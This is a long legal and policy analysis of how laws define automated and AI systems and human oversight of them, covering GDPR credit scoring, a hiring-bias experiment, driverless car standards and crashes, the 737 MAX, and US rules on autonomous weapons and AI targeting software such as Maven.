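The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. The applicant would be unable to use the GDPR's rules on such decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank would generally be unable to explain the score, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

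Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the bank clerk therefore acts after the decision has been made, and the clerk's signature does not make it a human decision. The clerk's actions are still evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score, regardless of its written lending policy. This test is better than New York's because it depends on what the lender does, not on the weights it writes down.

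But the test is a threshold, and the Court gave no figure for it. If another bank refuses only 55 of every 100 applicants with the same low scores, SCHUFA may not be making automated decisions about that bank's customers, even though its software does the same thing for both banks. The agency's duties therefore depend on how its clients use its scores. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes that the German court still had to examine whether national law provided a valid exception, which might allow the scoring.

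The reasoning applies somewhat differently to hiring. SCHUFA keeps its own records on consumers and is responsible for them under the GDPR, whereas the vendor of a job-application screener usually processes data on the employer's behalf. The employer would therefore normally have the duties under Article 22. If it almost always follows the score, it could not easily avoid those duties by having a person sign off on the decision.

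In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Case C-203/22), the Court explained what a person can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If the credit agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

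### How far people follow a biased tool

A threshold of human involvement protects applicants only if the human corrects the tool's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and all four had work histories that other people had rated as similarly good. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and membership of student and heritage groups indicated each man's race. Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three rounds, they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on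 how three real language models had ranked such résumés.

With four qualified candidates and three places, an attentive participant had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the two from the same group were white. These are the results for the eight well-paid occupations, which include nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
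|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices matched the tool's almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly. The eight low-paid occupations showed much the same pattern.

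The 90 per cent figure is the share of rounds in which participants picked two white men and one other man, not the share of white men among the people they picked. On those figures, a qualified white candidate had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview, and an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55 per cent chance. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.58, well below the 0.8 mark. Without recommendations, the chances were almost equal.

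The tool influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. They chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs about 45 percentage points less often when it recommended only candidates from the other racial group. An employer therefore cannot show that a score had little influence by asking recruiters what they thought of it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation can change people's choices, because the same participants chose evenly without one. It is weaker evidence about real recruitment. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, none of them would have to work with the person they chose, and the tool was a simulation. The equal résumés are the most important limitation, because following the tool is a harmless and natural way to choose between four candidates who are about equally good. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate,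 so the experiment does not show whether people would follow it to a clearly worse choice.

The researchers also discarded 774 of the original 2,300 rounds, leaving 1,526. They removed 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate and 429 because an error had produced the wrong mix of recommendations.

### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review can fairly object that these participants were not trained reviewers. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, and they want people to stay in the process because people are flexible and can be held to account. Earlier research on whether people reduce or amplify a tool's bias has given inconsistent results.

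But authority to overrule the tool is not enough. The participants had complete authority, since nobody else made the choice, and they had the full résumés. In California, a business could cite both facts as signs of genuine human involvement. The California test's remaining requirement is that the reviewer know how to interpret the output.

There is little evidence so far that training helps. Some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. These participants' choices followed racial stereotypes less, with shifts of about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

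Noticing the bias seems to help more. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 260 people used a tool that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. Participants relied less on its recommendations once they noticed the bias. A recruiter who sees one application at a time has almost no chance of noticing, because the bias shows only in how many people from each group passed. So the employer would have to show recruiters those totals as well as the applications.

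Reviewers also need time. The four-minute limit gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate, a pace the researchers chose to match real résumé screening. Other studies they cite suggest that people depend on AI less when a task is easy, and that explanations help more when it is hard. A reviewer who must approve 200 files in a morning has neither an easy task nor helpful explanations, and the same may be true of an officer who must approve targets quickly.

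An employer could test whether its reviewers make a difference by hiding the score from them on a random sample of applications. Suppose reviewers invite 30 of 100 low-scoring applicants when they can't see the score, but only 4 of 100 similar applicants when they can. The score is keeping out about 26 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, whatever weight the hiring policy gives it. If reviewers invited 4 in both cases, they would be reaching the same view as the score independently. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in Colorado that experienced recruiters often do this. New York's rule does not require an employer to run such a test before deciding that the law does not apply.

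## Vehicles and machines: laws that cover the chain from sensor to action

Vehicle law treats a driverless car's sensors, software and controls as one object. The car brakes without waiting for a person's approval, so the law cannot depend on how closely somebody reviewed the output. The law's central term comes from J3016, a voluntary standard written by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers.

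### What counts as an automated driving system

The current version of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Automated driving system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | Drives | No |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | No |
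| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | No |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | The same, and can stop safely by itself | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | The same, without set conditions | Nothing | Yes |

The international text *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, from iTeh Standards, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the "hardware and software that are collectively capable" of performing the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling.

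Because no single part of a car can do all the driving, the word "collectively" extends the definition to the cameras and radar, the detection model, the planning software and the computer they run on. The definition would cover the overheating processor that the OECD's 2019 account left out. It also covers a braking rule that an engineer wrote by hand, because J3016 has no equivalent of the EU's inference test.

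Several things that affect safety are outside the definition:

- **Driver assistance.** A Level 2 car can steer itself for hours without having an ADS. J3016 also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance from its levels, because they act only for a moment. In a car that does have an ADS, avoiding crashes is part of the ADS's job.
- **The choice of route.** J3016 treats destinations and waypoints as separate from the driving task. A routing service that sends a car towards a flooded street is therefore not clearly part of the ADS.
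- **Remote helpers.** J3016 lists their work under "fleet operations", along with repairs and dispatch.
- **Maps and roads.** The definition mentions neither. A map stored in the car probably counts as software if the car needs it to drive, but a worn lane marking or a broken traffic light does not.

The level depends on what the designers intended the person to do, even if the person does something else. Someone who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 or 2 feature is still the driver.

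States have written this vocabulary into law. Florida's statute repeats the J3016 definition almost word for word and treats the engaged ADS as the car's operator under traffic law. Texas's 2017 law also required the system to handle its own failures without human help, which seems to exclude Level 3. It made the system's owner the operator, which is more practical than Florida's approach because software cannot pay a fine.

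Until this year, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. In September 2025, for example, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is more like a report than an ordinary ticket, because it matters mainly to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The officer does not need to know whether a camera, a map or the planning software caused the violation.

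### Remote assistance: a person outside the definition

Robotaxi companies employ people who help cars from a distance. J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which the person controls the car, from remote assistance, in which the person gives it information or advice. One of the standard's drafters gave SAE International (2021) the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A remote driver would steer the car around the vehicle, whereas a remote assistant would tell the car that it may cross and let it drive itself.

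The British standards body also defines an automated system as performing the complete driving task even while it receives assistance (BSI, 2023). A company can therefore rely on remote staff every day and still have a system that legally counts as capable of the "entire" task.

An incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 shows how much the remote helper can matter. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

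Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo traced some earlier incidents to a software fault that let cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In Austin, by contrast, the car stopped and sent a person the right question. A test of the detection model might have shown its uncertainty about the bus's signals, but not that the person would give the wrong answer or that the planning software would accept it.

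In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none would disclose how often its staff intervene. About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas and must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The average communication delay was 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 for its US staff. Tesla's staff can also take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving under J3016.

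The Austin incident is weak evidence for the concerns about licences and delays that Markey's office uses it to raise, because the agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still when it requested help. It is much better evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The companies' refusal to disclose how often staff intervene is also serious, because a person who helps on every tenth trip is a regular part of the chain, even if the definition implies otherwise.

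Remote staff can also make a trip safer. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo defended its arrangements by saying that only a US-based team can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Legislators could regulate remote operators without redefining an automated driving system. Markey announced a bill on these operators' location, qualifications, delays and reporting. The French transport directorate DGITM (2024) explains that the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles already define a "remote intervention operator" and set safety requirements for the work, but do not let that person drive the vehicle.

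### Safety components in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The amended definition, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts a component as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

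In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first alternative to exclude software used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control. But they kept the second alternative and gave it priority. A program that adjusts a factory robot's speed to save electricity is therefore still a safety component if a fault could swing the robot's arm into a worker.

Being classified as high-risk under the Act has little direct effect on cars. The Act divides product laws into two lists. Makers of products covered by the first list, such as medical devices and toys, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Vehicles are covered by the second, for which only the classification rule and a few other provisions apply. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, which manufacturers then follow.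 The transport group ERTICO gives August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties begin for vehicle safety components, but the Act itself does not impose those duties on carmakers.

The 2026 amendments moved machinery from the first list to the second. According to Eurogip, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of its AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

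The Machinery Regulation has a wider boundary than the AI Act. As the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains, it covers complete machines and software that works as a safety component. It applies to a press that stops when a hand crosses a light beam, although the stopping rule involves no AI. If the manufacturer replaces the beam with a camera and a trained model, the same law still applies. Extra requirements may apply to the new part, but the press must be safe whether or not its software infers anything.

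### Tempe, 2018: six seconds and several faults

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own experimental ADS to the car, a Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. The software then repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It could not label her a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to handle pedestrians away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that with each new label, the software treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the next lane and that an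 unknown object would stay still, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

| Link in the chain | What happened | Part of a trained model? | Part of the ADS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Detected her in time | No | Yes |
| Classification | Kept changing its label | Probably | Yes |
| Tracking | Lost her path at each change | Probably not | Yes |
| Emergency response | Held back hard braking | No | Yes |
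| Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber had disabled it | No | No |
| Safety driver | Was looking at a phone | No | No |

The emergency response failed because of a deliberate rule. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent but suppressed extreme braking or steering, to avoid erratic reactions to false alarms, according to The Standard. The car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, so it had about 23 metres left. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have required 27 metres to stop:

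19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27

Full braking at that moment could not have prevented the collision if Herzberg had stayed in the car's path, but on these figures it would have cut the speed at impact to about 25 km/h. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 109 metres away and had ample room to stop.

A law limited to the model would cover the unstable labels, but it would not clearly cover the lost tracking history or the suppressed braking, either of which could make a mistaken label fatal. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll questioned why collision avoidance needed such detailed classification at all, since a car mainly has to know whether hitting an object would be dangerous. This is a good point about emergency braking, though a planner still needs some idea of how an object is likely to move.

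Even the ADS definition leaves out the probable cause given in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019): the operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that she braked about a second after the impact. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

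The NTSB's remedy extended beyond any definition of the car to include its human operators. In a letter to the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the NTSB (2019) recommended that companies testing an ADS on public roads submit a safety assessment for review, including how they would keep their operators attentive.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a fixed rule

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle to the airflow seemed too steep.

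An aircraft measures that angle with small vanes on the sides of its nose. The 737 MAX had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the vane it used gave a reading that was far too high. The software moved the tail to lower the nose, as its designers had specified. When the pilots corrected this, the software lowered the nose again.

MCAS used rules written by people, not a trained model, so a law limited to models would not cover it, and it probably would not meet the EU's definition of an AI system either. Besides the faulty sensor, the failures included the decision to rely on one sensor, the lack of information for pilots, and Boeing's assumption about how quickly they would respond. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but the NTSB noted in September 2019 that those tests did not include the other alarms a faulty sensor would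 set off. The real crews had to diagnose the problem while several warnings went off at once.

The repair was mostly simple logic. The revised software compares the readings from the two vanes and does not activate if they differ substantially. It also activates only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it.

The 737 MAX case supports a wide legal boundary but also shows its limits. Aviation regulators already certified the whole aircraft, and Boeing was clearly responsible for it. The US regulator still approved the plane, partly because it accepted Boeing's assumptions about the pilots and delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. A law that covers every link from sensor to action doesn't ensure that anyone tests how the links behave together when one fails.

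### Key Largo: when the human is still the driver

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance feature on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

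Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so Florida's rule that an engaged ADS is the operator did not apply, and McGee was the driver throughout. The victims' side relied on product liability, arguing that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

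In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

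Tesla's appeal does not appear to have been decided by early December. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to reject what they called a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

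Testing Autopilot's trained models would not have settled the main dispute. A car can recognise a parked SUV and still let a distracted driver use Autopilot on an unsuitable road. The manufacturer decides where drivers can switch Autopilot on and how the car checks that they are watching. These design choices are outside the model, and also outside the ADS definition because the car is only Level 2. If the appeals court accepts the business groups' argument, product liability may not cover some of them either, and manufacturers would have less reason to improve them.

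### What a wide boundary costs, and why engineers want one

A carmaker may buy its radar from one company, its chips from another and its detection software from a third. If one firm is responsible for the finished car, an injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. But that firm may not have the supplier's training data or test results. For most high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. That rule does not directly apply to cars or machinery, and it is not among those the Commission must copy into the Machinery Regulation. Carmakers and machine builders therefore have to get this information and access through their own contracts or other laws.

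Testing only the whole car can also hide a weak part. Suppose a camera misses 1 in 100 pedestrians by day and 1 in 5 at night, while the radar misses 1 in 50 at any time. The car fails to react only if both miss, and their mistakes are independent. In a test with 9,500 pedestrians by day and 500 at night, the expected number of failures is:

9,500 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 1.9 + 2 = 3.9

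A failure rate of about four in 10,000 may look acceptable, even though the camera is very poor at night. If the radar breaks, or the manufacturer removes it to save money, the car will miss one in five pedestrians at night.

Engineers answer that testing parts separately is worse, because safety depends on how the parts interact. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). For example, NASA's investigators concluded that its Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because unfolding the legs produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. The software registered this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the ground.

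These two problems need different tests, and a regulator can require both. The manufacturer can test the complete car and then repeat the test with one part disabled or giving false information. For Uber, that would have meant sending a dummy pedestrian across a closed road, away from any crosswalk, with the Volvo's emergency braking off and the safety driver looking down.

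## Weapon systems and targeting software in US defence policy

An armed drone senses, decides and acts much as a driverless car does, and the US Department of Defense also regulates it as a whole. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it covers the drone's sensors, software and warhead together. It is much less clear whether the directive covers a program at headquarters that picks the building for the drone to hit.

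### A definition based on what the weapon does

The current edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system doesn't mention AI. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s and arguably fits the definition. A weapon of that kind could recognise a transmitter by a fixed rule about radio signals, which might not count as inference under the EU AI Act. The directive adds requirements for weapons that use AI, on matters such as robustness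 and the department's ethical principles for AI, but these don't affect whether the directive applies.

An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only the targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. People often describe semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop" and supervised ones as having a human "on the loop".

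The definition in the 2012 edition referred to a "human operator", as FAS quoted it at the time, and the 2023 edition dropped the word "human". The operator must still be a person, because the glossary defines the term that way. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news report, described the directive's core as unchanged.

The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and attack targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has chosen. A drone fits both definitions if it has software that can choose targets but its manual forbids using that software.

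The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril come close to this. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator *on* the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. That practice would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use, although an order or a software setting could change the practice.

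Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a force used such a weapon autonomously or under an operator's control. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

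A US Department of Defense directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorisation bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard of human judgment does not mean manual control. A person can exercise that judgment before the launch by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

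The directive does not ban any type of weapon either. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report of one in use. The directive sets up a procedure for approving such weapons, though Tan may be right about current practice.

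The US government defended the vagueness of "appropriate" in 2016, when it told the United Nations that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has seconds to act, while an officer sending a drone over a town may have hours. But the vagueness makes the standard hard to enforce, because someone could consider almost any arrangement appropriate.

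Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. If a commander allows a drone 30 minutes to search five square kilometres and it attacks something outside that area, it has failed to meet this requirement, regardless of how one interprets human judgment.

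### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Before the department starts formal development of an autonomous weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A second review takes place before the weapon enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

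Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only "materiel", meaning equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by selecting only equipment;
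- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The last group could include a device that jams radar. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
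| Sentry gun that selects and shoots intruders while a guard can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes, because it targets people |
| Drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and destroys them | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars and blocks their signals | Autonomous | No |

People can still die under the limit to equipment, because a crewed aircraft is equipment and the text does not require the target to be unoccupied.

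An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by its approval. This rule is as vague as the EU's "substantial modification" about how much change is needed, but more specific about which kinds of change matter. A radar-hunting drone approved for open desert would probably need a new review before the army could use it in a city, even if nobody had changed its code.

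In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the requirement for human judgment or the testing rules. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. According to AGORA's copy of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end it by issuing a new edition. But Congress may hear about a waiver only after the weapon is in use, and the act does not require anyone to tell the public.

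### A tank formation that scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons becomes hard to draw when an operator selects a group of targets. The Department of Defense allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group.

In Just Security, Tan tests this definition with an example. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

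Suppose there were 12 tanks, which began to scatter 20 minutes before the drones arrived and could drive at 15 km/h in any direction. Each could then be up to 5 km away, so the swarm has to search a circle of about 79 square kilometres:

π × 5² ≈ 79

Suppose also that eight tanks of the same model from another unit are already in that circle. If eight drones each attack a different tank and cannot tell the units apart, they will attack on average 4.8 tanks from the original formation and 3.2 from the other unit. The chance that all eight targets come from the original formation is about 0.4 per cent.

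The other tanks may be lawful targets, but no operator selected them, and one could be beside a clinic that nobody checked. Whether the weapon is autonomous depends on what its designers intend it to do next.

| What the swarm does when the tanks scatter | Who selects the targets? | Probable category |
|---|---|---|
| Has followed each of the 12 tanks without a break since the operator chose them | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
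| Sends new pictures to the operator, who chooses again | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Attacks any tank of that model in the area | The swarm | Autonomous |
| Attacks tanks that it calculates probably belonged to the formation | Disputed | Unclear, but more likely autonomous |

The directive allows some uncertainty. A missile that locks on to its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the procedures for firing it "maximize the probability" that its seeker will detect only the chosen targets. A manufacturer could argue that the swarm's calculation serves the same purpose. But the missile's crew limits what the seeker will find before they fire, whereas the swarm itself classifies each vehicle as part of the group or not, which is very close to the directive's definition of target selection.

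If the designers want the swarm to keep hunting, they should treat this as an autonomous mode and request senior review. Otherwise, the drones should ask the operator to choose again, and break off the attack if jamming blocks the request. Tan wants the Pentagon to settle such cases by clarifying how tightly bounded a target group must be. A useful rule would also set how long a group counts as the same group after the operator last saw it.

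### What lies outside the directive

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security or the police, whatever weapons they use.

The directive also excludes cyber operations, even those in which a program selects an enemy air-defence network, breaks in and shuts it down. It excludes mines, including sea mines that detect the sound of a passing ship and select it as a target without human help. Unarmed vehicles and aircraft are excluded too. If a surveillance drone finds a tank and passes its position to an armed drone, only the armed drone is clearly covered.

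Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, and the senior review comes only before formal development. This lets engineers experiment, but they may choose a design that leaves an operator little room to intervene and that can be expensive to change later. A laboratory cannot avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype, because the department counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding.

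The exclusion that matters most for AI is the last on the department's list, "systems that are not weapon systems".

### Software that nominates targets

In a modern air strike, software can combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals into one map long before anyone arms a weapon. A model labels the objects it detects, for example as missile launchers or command posts. The program ranks these objects as possible targets and may suggest which aircraft or missile to use against each. An officer approves a target, a crew receives its coordinates, and a guided bomb flies to them.

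The bomb is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected its target. The software's status is less clear. According to the department's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon can have functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators". The directive's testing rules apply if a drone's own computer does this, but probably not if a separate program at headquarters does it, because that program probably isn't a weapon system.

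A targeting program is arguably not part of a weapon system, because it can serve hundreds of weapons, each of which would work with coordinates from any other source. The Pentagon's dictionary could support the opposite view, since it defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need.

Even if the program counted, the officer's approval would normally make the whole arrangement semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. The directive does not set a minimum time for the officer's decision or require the officer to see the evidence behind a nomination. People often follow a ranked list, as the hiring experiments found, so a program can strongly influence which targets a force attacks even though a person formally selects all of them.

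### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and targeting data for US forces. The Pentagon made it a formal acquisition programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how carefully anyone checked the targets. If 20 officers had shared the work around the clock, one of them could have spent almost half an hour on each target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war.

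In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the military had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in Iran. He said planners now ask the software what to attack, which weapons to use and how to organise the strikes. Specialists on a human planning staff check each other's work, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how the AI reached its answer.

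One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so there was no official public account of why the strike happened.

US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. These reports may be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the strike's records, and officials may prefer some explanations to others.

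Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame. Their statements are compatible with the press reports, because software can work as intended on information that is years out of date.

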